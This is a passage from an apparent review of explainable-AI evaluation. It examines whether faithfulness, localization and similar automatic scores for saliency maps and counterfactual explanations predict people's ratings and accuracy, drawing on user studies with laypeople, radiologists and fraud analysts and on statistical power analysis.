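| Where people looked | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| What people outlined | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

Neither attribution method was better overall. On objects, people made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI, because Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which tells them apart. On indoor scenes, XRAI did much worse. It tended to choose plain areas with clear edges, such as a chair seat or a dark screen, while Grad-CAM often picked out the dishes on a dining table. On landscapes, people made fewer errors with Grad-CAM, but the difference was significant only in the first experiment.

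Müller and colleagues then gave the same segments to the classifier that the maps explained, a ResNet-152 trained on 365 kinds of scene, and counted how often the right answer was among its top five predictions. For objects, this was 50% with XRAI and 30% with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, it was zero with XRAI and 15% with Grad-CAM, although 15% is only three of 20 pictures. In both cases, people also did better with the method that scored higher. For indoor scenes, the classifier failed on every segment, so its results can't show which method is better.

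This is weak evidence of divergence between faithfulness and human performance. Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the classifier largely agreed about the two attribution methods. The striking disagreement was about the segments based on human attention. For objects, people did equally well with segments that people had outlined and segments based on gaze, but the classifier had the right answer in its top five for 80% of the outlined segments and only 35% of the gaze segments. The gaze segments often consisted of several separate blobs, which may have reduced the classifier's accuracy but not people's. That difference matters for comparing people with machines, but a benchmark of attribution methods does not include segments that people made.

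Researchers who test maps by hiding everything outside the highlighted area can compare methods, but they cannot show that any map helps. Müller and colleagues point out that the natural comparison is the whole photograph, which people would recognise more easily than any 5% of it. The experiments with faces, food and animals have the same limitation. Only one of the four studies, by Colin and colleagues, shows whether people do better with a map than without one.

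The apparent agreement also depends on how much of the picture is visible. When Müller and colleagues showed the classifier more of each indoor scene, XRAI overtook all the other sources once about 25% of the picture was visible. With more than 30% visible, the right answer was in the classifier's top five for up to 90% of the scenes. Insertion averages over all sizes of the visible area, so it could well rank XRAI above Grad-CAM for offices and dining rooms, even though people who saw only the top 5% made nearly three times as many errors with XRAI.

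## Do the scores predict the ratings people give, or the work of professionals?

In the experiments on predicting classifiers and recognising fragments, members of the public did short tasks that researchers had invented. Much of the other evidence from people consists of ratings, which are cheap enough to collect by the hundred thousand. A smaller amount comes from professionals such as radiologists and fraud analysts, whose decisions are closer to those that explanations are meant to improve.

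### Ratings of image explanations

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods in a dataset called PASTA. Fourteen of the methods work on the image itself, and six list concepts such as "beak" or "wheel" that the classifier relied on. The researchers applied the methods to several classifiers and 1,000 pictures, including indoor scenes, animals, vehicles and monuments. They trained 24 annotators, all based in India. Each explanation received ratings from five annotators, who answered six questions on a scale of one to five. Two questions asked whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the label and whether it could be trusted. Two asked how easy it was to understand, for the annotator and for people in general. The last two asked how much the explanation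 changed when the picture was altered.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also computed a faithfulness score for the image-based methods. The score is high if the classifier's confidence changes a lot when the pixels ranked as important are altered, but little when those ranked as unimportant are. They computed four versions, altering the pixels with black patches, two kinds of noise or the ROAD filling. Across all six questions, the correlations between this score and the ratings were between −0.07 and 0.11. The highest accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The dataset is large enough for a correlation of 0.03 to be statistically significant, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the correlations are small.

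The results for ResNet-50 are similar. LIME, which hides patches of a picture and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, had the best average faithfulness with the ROAD filling (0.15), but its maps got the lowest average rating on the first question (2.51 out of 5). FullGrad, which adds up gradients from many layers, got the highest rating (3.50), with a faithfulness of 0.11. The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.2, so the order of the methods by faithfulness is uncertain.

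Stability was more closely related to the ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how much each map changed when they added noise to the picture. People tended to prefer maps that changed less, but the correlation reached only −0.33, which the researchers consider weak.

The first question is almost directly about plausibility, which faithfulness scores are not meant to measure, so the lack of correlation does not count against them. PASTA's annotators rated the explanations without using them for anything, so the ratings cannot show whether the highly rated maps would help anyone find a classifier's mistakes. Kazmierczak and colleagues nevertheless write that human evaluations excel at assessing how useful explanations are.

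The researchers then trained a model, PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. A pretrained network encodes the picture with the heatmap laid over it, and a small second network turns this encoding and the predicted label into a rating. They tested the model on pictures and methods that were not in its training data. On the first question, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84, although they were also counted in finding the most common rating. On ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 for the model and 0.72 for a single annotator.

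An automatic score can therefore predict ratings much better than faithfulness scores do, if researchers build it for that purpose. But PASTA-score has no access to the classifier's inner workings, so it cannot distinguish a faithful map from an attractive false one. When Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE to choose masks by PASTA-score alone, the resulting maps marked areas that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour and left out others that mattered.

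PASTA compares methods that differ in many ways. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used the plain gradient for every map and varied how they trained the classifier. One version had ordinary training, another learned from pictures altered to fool it, and a third did the same but also smoothed its internal feature maps. For small photographs and pictures of clothing, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the classifier's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table also gives the ROAD scores, where higher is better.

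| | Ordinary training | Altered pictures | Altered pictures and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ratings rose by more than a point, while the faithfulness score hardly changed. In their comments, students often called the first kind of map too noisy and praised the third kind for matching the object better. Sparsity rose with the ratings, but in PASTA people rated sparser maps slightly lower, so sparsity is no more dependable a predictor than faithfulness.

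The trust ratings show that ratings can be poor evidence of help, because clearer maps made the students trust the less accurate classifiers more. Those classifiers, which used smoothing, were right about 80% of the time on ordinary test pictures, compared with about 90% for the ones with ordinary training. They resisted deliberate attacks better, but the students were judging the classification of ordinary pictures.

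### Radiologists

Localization scores can predict ratings fairly well when the raters want a map to locate something. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists who did not see the reference boxes rated heatmaps from an image-generating model adapted to locate findings on chest X-rays. Intersection over union with those boxes correlated with their ratings at 0.46 and 0.43. A contrast score, which compares the heatmap's values inside and outside the box, correlated more strongly, at 0.60 and 0.54. These correlations are far stronger than any in PASTA for faithfulness, but these heatmaps were meant to find abnormalities, not to explain a classifier's answer.

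Saliency maps for ordinary classifiers are often less well placed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the region 88.8% of the time. The first network did best on enlarged hearts, with 96.4% at one hospital, but radiologists need little help locating the heart. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, none of the seven radiologists who judged five saliency maps agreed that the maps were specific.

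Testing whether better scores go with better diagnoses requires a study that measures both for more than one method. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. The researchers trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays. They drew maps with Grad-CAM and with TMME, which combines attention weights and gradients from many layers. TMME did better on every automatic score. On the dataset that supplied the user study's X-rays, TMME scored 0.04 on a version of deletion, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). On a localization score, which measures how much of the highlighted area lies on the pneumothorax, TMME scored 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11 (higher is better).

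One experienced radiologist and two in training then read 160 X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. They saw each X-ray first with the transformer's prediction and then again with a map. They rated TMME maps useful 47% of the time and Grad-CAM maps 39%. Nearly all of this difference came from X-rays that the transformer got wrong, where they rated TMME useful in 41 of 90 readings and Grad-CAM in 27 of 90. When the transformer correctly detected a pneumothorax, they rated TMME useful in 47 of 90 readings and Grad-CAM in 46 of 90.

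A map could well help when the prediction is wrong. Some maps showed that the transformer was relying on a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A radiologist who notices this has a reason to reject the prediction. The participants said afterwards that the maps had helped them see such weaknesses, but their diagnoses hardly changed. With TMME maps they found the pneumothorax in 86 of 135 readings, up from 83 without a map, and with Grad-CAM maps they did not improve. When the transformer wrongly predicted a pneumothorax, they disagreed in 70 of 90 readings both before and after seeing a map.

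TMME did better on the automatic scores, the ratings and the diagnoses, but this is very weak evidence that the three measures agree. The study compares only two methods, and the advantage in diagnosis is three readings. The radiologists always saw the map second, so another look at the X-ray could have produced the same gain. Wollek and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Poolpol and colleagues, who cite their study, leave the relation between faithfulness tests and clinical usefulness to future work.

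The order of reading is also a problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, which reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without a map and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. The maps scored 0.91 in the pointing game, so the result is consistent with well-placed maps helping people search for tumours. But radiologists are likely to be faster the second time they see an image, and may be more accurate too. The study also tested only Grad-CAM, so it can't show that a method with a lower score would have helped less.

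*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps well, but that the most rigorous studies of their decisions are less encouraging. In one study it describes, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI system's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised this only to 88.5%, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. Most of the improvement came from knowing the AI's prediction, so comparing doctors who had maps with doctors who had no AI would have overstated the maps' benefit.

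### Fraud analysts

Evidence from outside imaging can show whether the weak relation between scores and people's ratings or work is specific to heatmaps. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, examined models that estimate risk from tables of data, such as the details of a card payment or a loan application. It used Shapley attribution, the rule behind SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the model's output by comparing the model's predictions with and without that feature. Since a model needs some value in every field, someone has to choose what replaces an absent feature, just as they would for a deleted pixel. The study compared eight such choices and kept everything else the same.

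The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. They saw the model's risk score for each case. Most cases also had an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a few short written reasons. The rest had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, said how confident they were, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

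The table gives the automatic scores and the effects on people as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
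| The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in a set range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from other cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, but each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
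| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No form of explanation reliably changed accuracy. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the highest odds ratio, 1.19, would raise that to about 83%, and the lowest, 0.76, would lower it to about 75%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so modest effects in either direction remain possible. Several forms made people more confident, and the form that draws values from similar cases had the largest effect (odds ratio 1.58). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people rely on a system too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with that concern, but it doesn't show that people accepted more of the model's mistakes.

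The forms with the best automatic scores were among the most confusing. The form that replaces absent features with zero had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity, 0.57. The form with the best insertion score had the second-lowest clarity, 0.68. The clearest form had an average deletion score and tied for the worst insertion score. This may be partly because people saw only four features, whereas deletion and insertion test the ranking of all of them, up to 54 in the fraud data.

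Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's automatic scores predicted people's responses to it, controlling for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the usual scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. They did not run this test for accuracy, so their conclusion that the scores fail to predict how useful explanations are for decisions goes beyond what they tested. The eight forms also did not differ reliably in accuracy, which left little for a score to predict. The researchers add that results may differ for images. A fraud analyst reads named features with numbers attached, while a person looking at a heatmap has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common.

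### Counterfactual explanations

Several scores together might predict people's judgements even if no single score does. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to be different for a model to change its answer. For example, one might show that a model would call a poisonous mushroom edible if the mushroom smelled different. In the study, 167 online participants rated 85 such explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings.

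The researchers computed seven automatic scores, including how many features change and how closely the altered case resembles real ones. Across all 85 explanations, only one score correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31), and the other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. They then tried all 127 combinations of the scores with five kinds of statistical model, and tested how well each predicted the ratings of explanations it had not been fitted to. On average, every kind of model they could fit reliably did worse than always guessing the mean rating. Their most detailed example is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best model used three scores and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

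Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the scores don't provide complementary information. The small sample could also explain the result. They fitted the models separately for each topic, with only 25 or 30 explanations, and a model with seven inputs can easily fit the noise in so few cases. They calculated that the study could reliably detect a combination of all seven scores only if it explained at least 40% of the variation in people's ratings. The study therefore rules out a very good substitute for those ratings but not a moderately good one.

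A larger sample might not be enough to find a general formula, because the relations between scores and ratings changed with the topic. The diversity score, which is high when the changed features are largely independent of one another, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. A formula that gave diversity a fixed weight would be wrong for one of the two topics.

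## How strong is the evidence of a mismatch?

Most of the studies described so far report that automatic scores fail to predict what people do with an explanation. A study may find no relation because none exists or because it had little chance of detecting one.

The studies also make different comparisons. Colin and colleagues tested whether methods with better faithfulness scores helped people more. Nguyen and colleagues compared maps from the same method, to see whether people did better with those that had better localization scores.

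Comparing methods can give a different answer from comparing maps made by the same method. Suppose Grad-CAM maps score better than plain gradient maps and also help people more. The score then predicts help across methods. But the highest-scoring Grad-CAM maps may be of pictures with one large object, where nobody needs a map, so the score may not predict which Grad-CAM maps help more.

### Too few methods

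A handful of points can line up by luck, so a small study needs a very high correlation before it can rule luck out. By the usual standard, a result is significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no relation. With $n$ points, the correlation has to exceed

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table. For six methods $t$ is 2.78, so the correlation must exceed 0.81. The table applies the formula to the main studies.

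| Study | Number compared | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Refiano | 3 methods | 0.997 |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 methods, including a random ranking | 0.88 |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 methods for each classifier | 0.81 |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 8 forms of explanation | 0.71 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 pictures for each method and collection | 0.16 |

A score whose true correlation with people's performance was 0.6 would be quite useful, but a study of six methods would find a significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. If such a study found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) would still run from −0.81 to 0.81.

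Colin and colleagues plotted the results of six methods on three classifiers together, which gives 18 points. If the points were independent, a correlation of 0.47 would be statistically significant. But the same six methods appear three times, and differences between the classifiers can hide a relation across the methods or make one appear where there is none. This also weakens one of their positive findings, that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. On the fox task, the regions looked alike with every method and no method helped, so this finding may largely reflect the difference between the fox task and the other two.

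The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats Colin and colleagues' suggestion that more faithful maps might be less useful, but also says the pattern across tasks seems "very random". We would expect that from so few points. If the true correlation were 0.3, more than a quarter of samples of six methods would show a negative correlation.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another comparison with the same problem, an experiment by Kares and colleagues that tested three saliency methods on ImageNet. Which method came out best depended on whether the measure was people's ratings, their performance on objective tasks or automatic scores. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a random score would match people's ranking one time in six, and a good score could fail to match it if two methods were nearly tied.

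Existing methods also differ in ways other than faithfulness, so if the more faithful maps are harder to read, the two effects could cancel out. Baer and colleagues add that score differences are often small and may be too small to affect what people can do.

A study would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing that many would cost roughly $1,450 at Colin and colleagues' rate of about $50 a method. Finding 29 methods that differ enough to be worth comparing may be harder, since even the broad benchmark by Klein and colleagues covered only 17.

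### What 150 pictures can show

It is much easier to collect pictures than methods, so comparisons within a method are more precise. The highest correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found was 0.22, between people's accuracy with Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet and the maps' overlap with the human-drawn box. To get a confidence interval, statisticians first stretch the scale with the inverse hyperbolic tangent:

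$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.22) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{150 - 3}} = 0.224 \pm 0.162$$

Converting the two ends back gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.37, so the data fit a small positive relation better than none.

This result calls for some caution because it was the best of many. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods on two sets of images, and only Grad-CAM on ImageNet produced correlations above the threshold of 0.16. If there were no relation in any of the four cases, at least one of four independent tests would look significant about 19% of the time. The pointing game's correlation of 0.21 adds little evidence, since it comes from the same maps and answers.

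For the other three combinations, the correlations ranged from −0.12 (interval −0.27 to 0.04) to 0.07 (interval −0.09 to 0.23), so a strong relation between the scores and the recorded accuracies is unlikely. The true relation could still be stronger, because the recorded accuracies were very rough.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had far more data, but they did not test their scores against accuracy, so their data don't show whether better-scoring explanations lead to better decisions.

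### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose 80% of people would judge a certain picture correctly. If we ask only two people, there is a 64% chance that both are right, a 32% chance that one is and a 4% chance that neither is, so the picture's recorded accuracy will be 100%, 50% or 0%. This randomness makes any relation between accuracy and the automatic scores harder to detect.

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and the rest is noise. The correlation we should expect to observe is

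$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the score} \times \text{reliability of the accuracies}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues had an average of 2.07 people judge each ImageNet picture with a Grad-CAM map. They do not state how they combined the answers for each picture, so the following calculation assumes a simple average of two answers. It also assumes that the localization score contains no noise, because recomputing it from the same map and box gives the same number.

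Assume further that the true accuracies of the pictures average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The real variance is then $0.2^2 = 0.04$. For a picture with true accuracy $p$, the average of two answers has a noise variance of $p(1-p)/2$. Over all the pictures, $p(1-p)$ averages $0.8 - 0.8^2 - 0.04 = 0.12$, so the noise variance is 0.06. The reliability is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.06} = 0.4$$

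A true correlation of 0.35 would appear as $0.35 \times \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.22$, the value Nguyen and colleagues observed. Even a score that perfectly predicted every picture's true accuracy would correlate at only 0.63 with the recorded accuracies.

An average of 0.8 is too low for these pictures, because people with Grad-CAM maps were right about 89% of the time when the classifier was right. The table repeats the calculation with an average of 89%. The standard deviations are still assumptions, because two answers per picture are too few to estimate them well.

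| Assumed standard deviation | Reliability | True correlation that would appear as 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The standard deviation is probably not much below 0.1. Accuracy averaged 98%, 90% and 79% on the pictures that the classifier labelled with high, medium and low confidence. The differences between these groups alone imply a standard deviation of about 0.08, and accuracy must also vary between pictures within each group.

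The true correlation could be stronger once we allow for noise, but the correction is not evidence that it is. With a reliability of 0.4, the interval from 0.06 to 0.37 widens to about 0.10 to 0.58, so the true correlation is less certain than the original figures suggest. An observed correlation near zero stays near zero after the correction. Noise could therefore hide a moderate relation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but it gives no reason to think there is one for the dogs or for Extremal Perturbation.

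Measuring each map's gain over no map would be a better test but a noisier one, because the estimate of people's accuracy without the map is just as imprecise. With a noise variance of 0.06 in each group, the difference has a noise variance of 0.12. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 0.1, a score that tracked them perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.28 with the measured gains. To raise the reliability of the measured gains to 0.8, a study would need about 96 people with the map and 96 without it for every picture.

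### When there is nothing to predict

The same formula applies when all the methods help people equally, or not at all. Any differences in the results are then noise, so the reliability of the results is close to zero, and even a good score will have close to zero correlation with them.

We can estimate how serious this problem was for Colin and colleagues from the $F$ statistic they report. $F$ is the variation between the groups' averages divided by the variation expected from chance alone, so a value near 1 means the groups differed about as much as they would by chance. The reliability of the averages is roughly $1 - 1/F$.

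| Task | $F$ | Reliability | Expected correlation for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 9.19 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Leaves | 4.29 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Foxes | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

On the foxes, even a perfect score would usually fall well short of the 0.81 needed for significance. The figures for the other tasks are somewhat inflated because they include the groups that saw no map or a control map. This matters most for the leaves, where five of the six real methods were nearly tied, so only the huskies and wolves provided a fair test of the scores.

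Gomez and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They recommended testing all the scores they discussed against an experiment with users, but said the "main issue" was that maps seemed to have only a small effect on people's understanding in existing studies. The fraud study and Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps on ImageNet both had this problem, because neither found reliable differences in accuracy.

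The quality of the score may not matter much to someone choosing a method for one of these tasks. If every map leaves accuracy unchanged, the one with the best deletion score won't help either. But we can learn little from such results about tasks where the choice of map does matter, and those exist. Müller found that saliency maps designed for a specific application led to better performance than standard ones in all the studies that compared them. A good test of an automatic score would use tasks where the choice of map matters.

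### Experiments that changed the maps

A study can avoid many of these problems by deliberately making some maps much better than others. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, did this with blurred photographs. Blur can shift what Grad-CAM maps highlight. In one example, the map for "fish" marked the man in the picture instead of the fish. They trained a network to take a blurred photograph and produce the map that an ordinary network would produce from the sharp one.

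They first checked how well the maps matched the areas that people marked as important. On blurred photographs, the ordinary network's maps matched these areas only 21% to 44% as well as maps from sharp photographs did, while the corrected maps matched them 69% to 79% as well. Studies of existing methods can't rely on a difference nearly this large.

In a second experiment, 155 people each saw seven photographs, with no blur, weak blur or strong blur. Each photograph came with the model's label and a heatmap. People spread probabilities over ten labels, and Zhang and colleagues counted the label they gave the highest probability as their answer. The researchers chose this format because yes-or-no questions reward lucky guesses, which they think may explain why some earlier studies found no effect of saliency maps.

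With weak blur, people mislabelled 18.2% of the photographs when they saw the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% when they saw the corrected ones. With every kind of map, they were right 99% of the time without blur, which left almost nothing to improve, and about 80% of the time with strong blur. An experiment that used only sharp or only very blurred photographs would have found no effect of map quality.

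The error rate halved, but the gain is uncertain because there were few errors. Each combination of blur and map had about 120 trials, so the comparison is between roughly 22 errors and 11. If we treat the two sets of trials as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about zero to 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that also accounts for differences among people and among photographs, which should give a more precise test.

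The result also supports plausibility more than faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the ordinary network's map of the sharp photograph, but they accept that the misplaced maps reflected how that network processed the blurred photograph. The map that marked the man may therefore have been faithful by the definition used for deletion and insertion. This makes the experiment better evidence for localization scores than for deletion and insertion scores. It also fits the finding that well-placed highlights help when people have trouble finding something.

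Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness more directly by inventing both the data and the classifier. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify wavy lines. Each line was a random walk with an added peak or valley covering 15% of its length. The AI answered "A" for an added peak and "B" for an added valley. Because the random walk had similar bumps, people needed the heatmap to find the added one. They still had to judge whether it was a peak or a valley, because the heatmap showed only where to look.

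Each person saw heatmaps of one quality level, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region covering the part that determined the answer. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so differences in sharpness or noise could not explain any effect. People practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the answers for 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Difference from fully correct heatmaps, in points (95% interval) |
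|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

On average, people did better with more correct heatmaps, so a score that measured this correctness accurately would have put the four groups in the right order. But there were large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people were right at least 80% of the time, while many others were close to guessing. With the two least correct kinds of heatmap, nobody was right more than 75% of the time.

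Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a drop of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would be large enough to matter. Between 70% and 55%, they found no significant drop and could rule out one that large. Between 100% and 85%, they could neither confirm a drop nor rule out one that large, so they called the comparison inconclusive. Studies that report "no correlation" between scores and performance rarely distinguish a small effect from a lack of evidence in this way.

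Differences like the one between 100% and 85% may be typical of real attribution methods, although Baer and colleagues say nobody knows where current methods fall on this scale. If they are typical, a study of this size could fail to detect that a better method helps people more.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues shows that faithfulness can matter when people depend on the map and the differences are large. It doesn't show that deletion or insertion predicts performance. The researchers knew the right region because they had put it there, whereas deletion estimates what mattered from how a classifier's output changes when the picture is damaged. They also used simple lines and a simulated AI, and the only map errors they tested were highlights shifted to one side, while real maps can be wrong in many other ways.

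Baer and colleagues describe three other experiments with similar results, in which deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate at tasks such as identifying birds and architectural styles. These experiments compared right explanations with clearly wrong ones, so they provide little evidence about the small differences between methods in a benchmark. In Colin and colleagues' study, a score that ranked the most helpful real maps above the control maps would at least have been correct for the biased classifier.

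The best support for an actual faithfulness score still comes from the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which the score based on keeping the top-ranked pixels had a rank correlation of 0.9 with people's performance. But like the negative studies, it compared few methods. With five methods, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Without the random ranking, the correlation across the other four is 0.8, and one at least that high would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

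Some of the published conclusions are therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Biessmann and Refiano used the words "are not correlated" in their title after comparing three methods on ten photographs. Colin and colleagues suggest that faithfulness scores may no longer be suited to advancing the field, but their evidence comes mainly from six methods on one classifier. Neither study can rule out a moderate or even fairly strong relation between the scores and how much the maps help people. However, no experiment has yet shown that deletion, insertion or pointing-game scores reliably predict which method will help people, so the burden of proof is on anyone who uses them as evidence that a method will.

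## Why might a more faithful map not help?

One possible reason is that faithfulness scores measure faithfulness badly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on assumptions. But even a perfect test might not solve the problem, because a map could mark exactly the regions that influenced the classifier and a person could still learn nothing from it.

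### Where the classifier looked, but not what it saw

A saliency map can show that a classifier relied on a fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their size, their shape or the colour of the fur. Colin and colleagues think this is why none of their maps helped people predict how a classifier would label red foxes and kit foxes. If the maps mark the ears of both species, and the ears look similar, a viewer can't learn a rule for predicting the label.

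To test the idea, they cut out the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how alike the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's responses to them and approximates human judgements of similarity well. In the table, a higher value means the patches looked more alike.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
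| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

In the fox task, where no map helped, every similarity value is at least 0.378. Ten of the 12 values for the other two tasks are below that. Colin and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of similarity, maps may stop helping no matter how faithful they are.

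However, the values overlap. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, yet people did significantly better with it than without maps. A cut-off at 0.378 would have excluded it.

Comparing methods within one task rules out the effect of other differences between tasks, but the evidence from these comparisons is mixed. On the huskies and wolves, the less alike the patches looked, the more the maps helped. Ranking the six methods from least to most similar patches gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest Utility, and the correlation between similarity and Utility is −0.97, which is significant even with six points. On the leaves the correlation is −0.62, but it drops to about zero if we leave out Gradient times Input. The husky result also has another possible explanation, which is that the similarity measure may partly reflect how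 clearly a map showed the classifier's bias. That classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, so a map that marked the background cleanly would pick out very different patches for the two answers.

*CRAFT* (2022), by several of the same researchers, tested the idea more directly by giving people the missing information. The method, also called CRAFT, cuts pictures into small crops and finds patterns that recur in the network's internal responses to them. It shows each pattern, or "concept", as a set of crops where it is strong, and adds heatmaps of where the concepts occur in a given picture. The researchers then repeated the experiment in which people predicted the three classifiers' outputs.

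With CRAFT, people predicted about 94% of the biased classifier's answers, and Utility was 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM. Utility was 1.15 on the leaves, barely above the best maps' 1.13, and 0.87 on the foxes, so people there did no better than those who had studied without any explanation. Concepts therefore added most where maps already worked well and added nothing on the foxes, the case that had suggested they were needed. Perhaps CRAFT's concepts did not capture what the classifier used to tell the two foxes apart, or perhaps people could not learn the difference from 15 examples.

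Müller is more optimistic, and reports that maps combined with concepts helped more than maps alone in every study that compared them. But the fox result in CRAFT, one of those studies, is an exception. Müller also warns that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method.

People sometimes misread a map even when the highlighted location should be enough to answer their question. In one experiment that Müller describes, people could not always tell from the maps whether a classifier relied on the picture itself or on a caption printed in it.

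### An answer to a different question

A map can also be faithful but explain something other than what the person wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes why a classifier answered "husky" from why it answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Fur may be good evidence that an animal is a dog but no help in choosing between breeds. Deletion and insertion scores track the probability of a single answer, so they test only the first kind of explanation.

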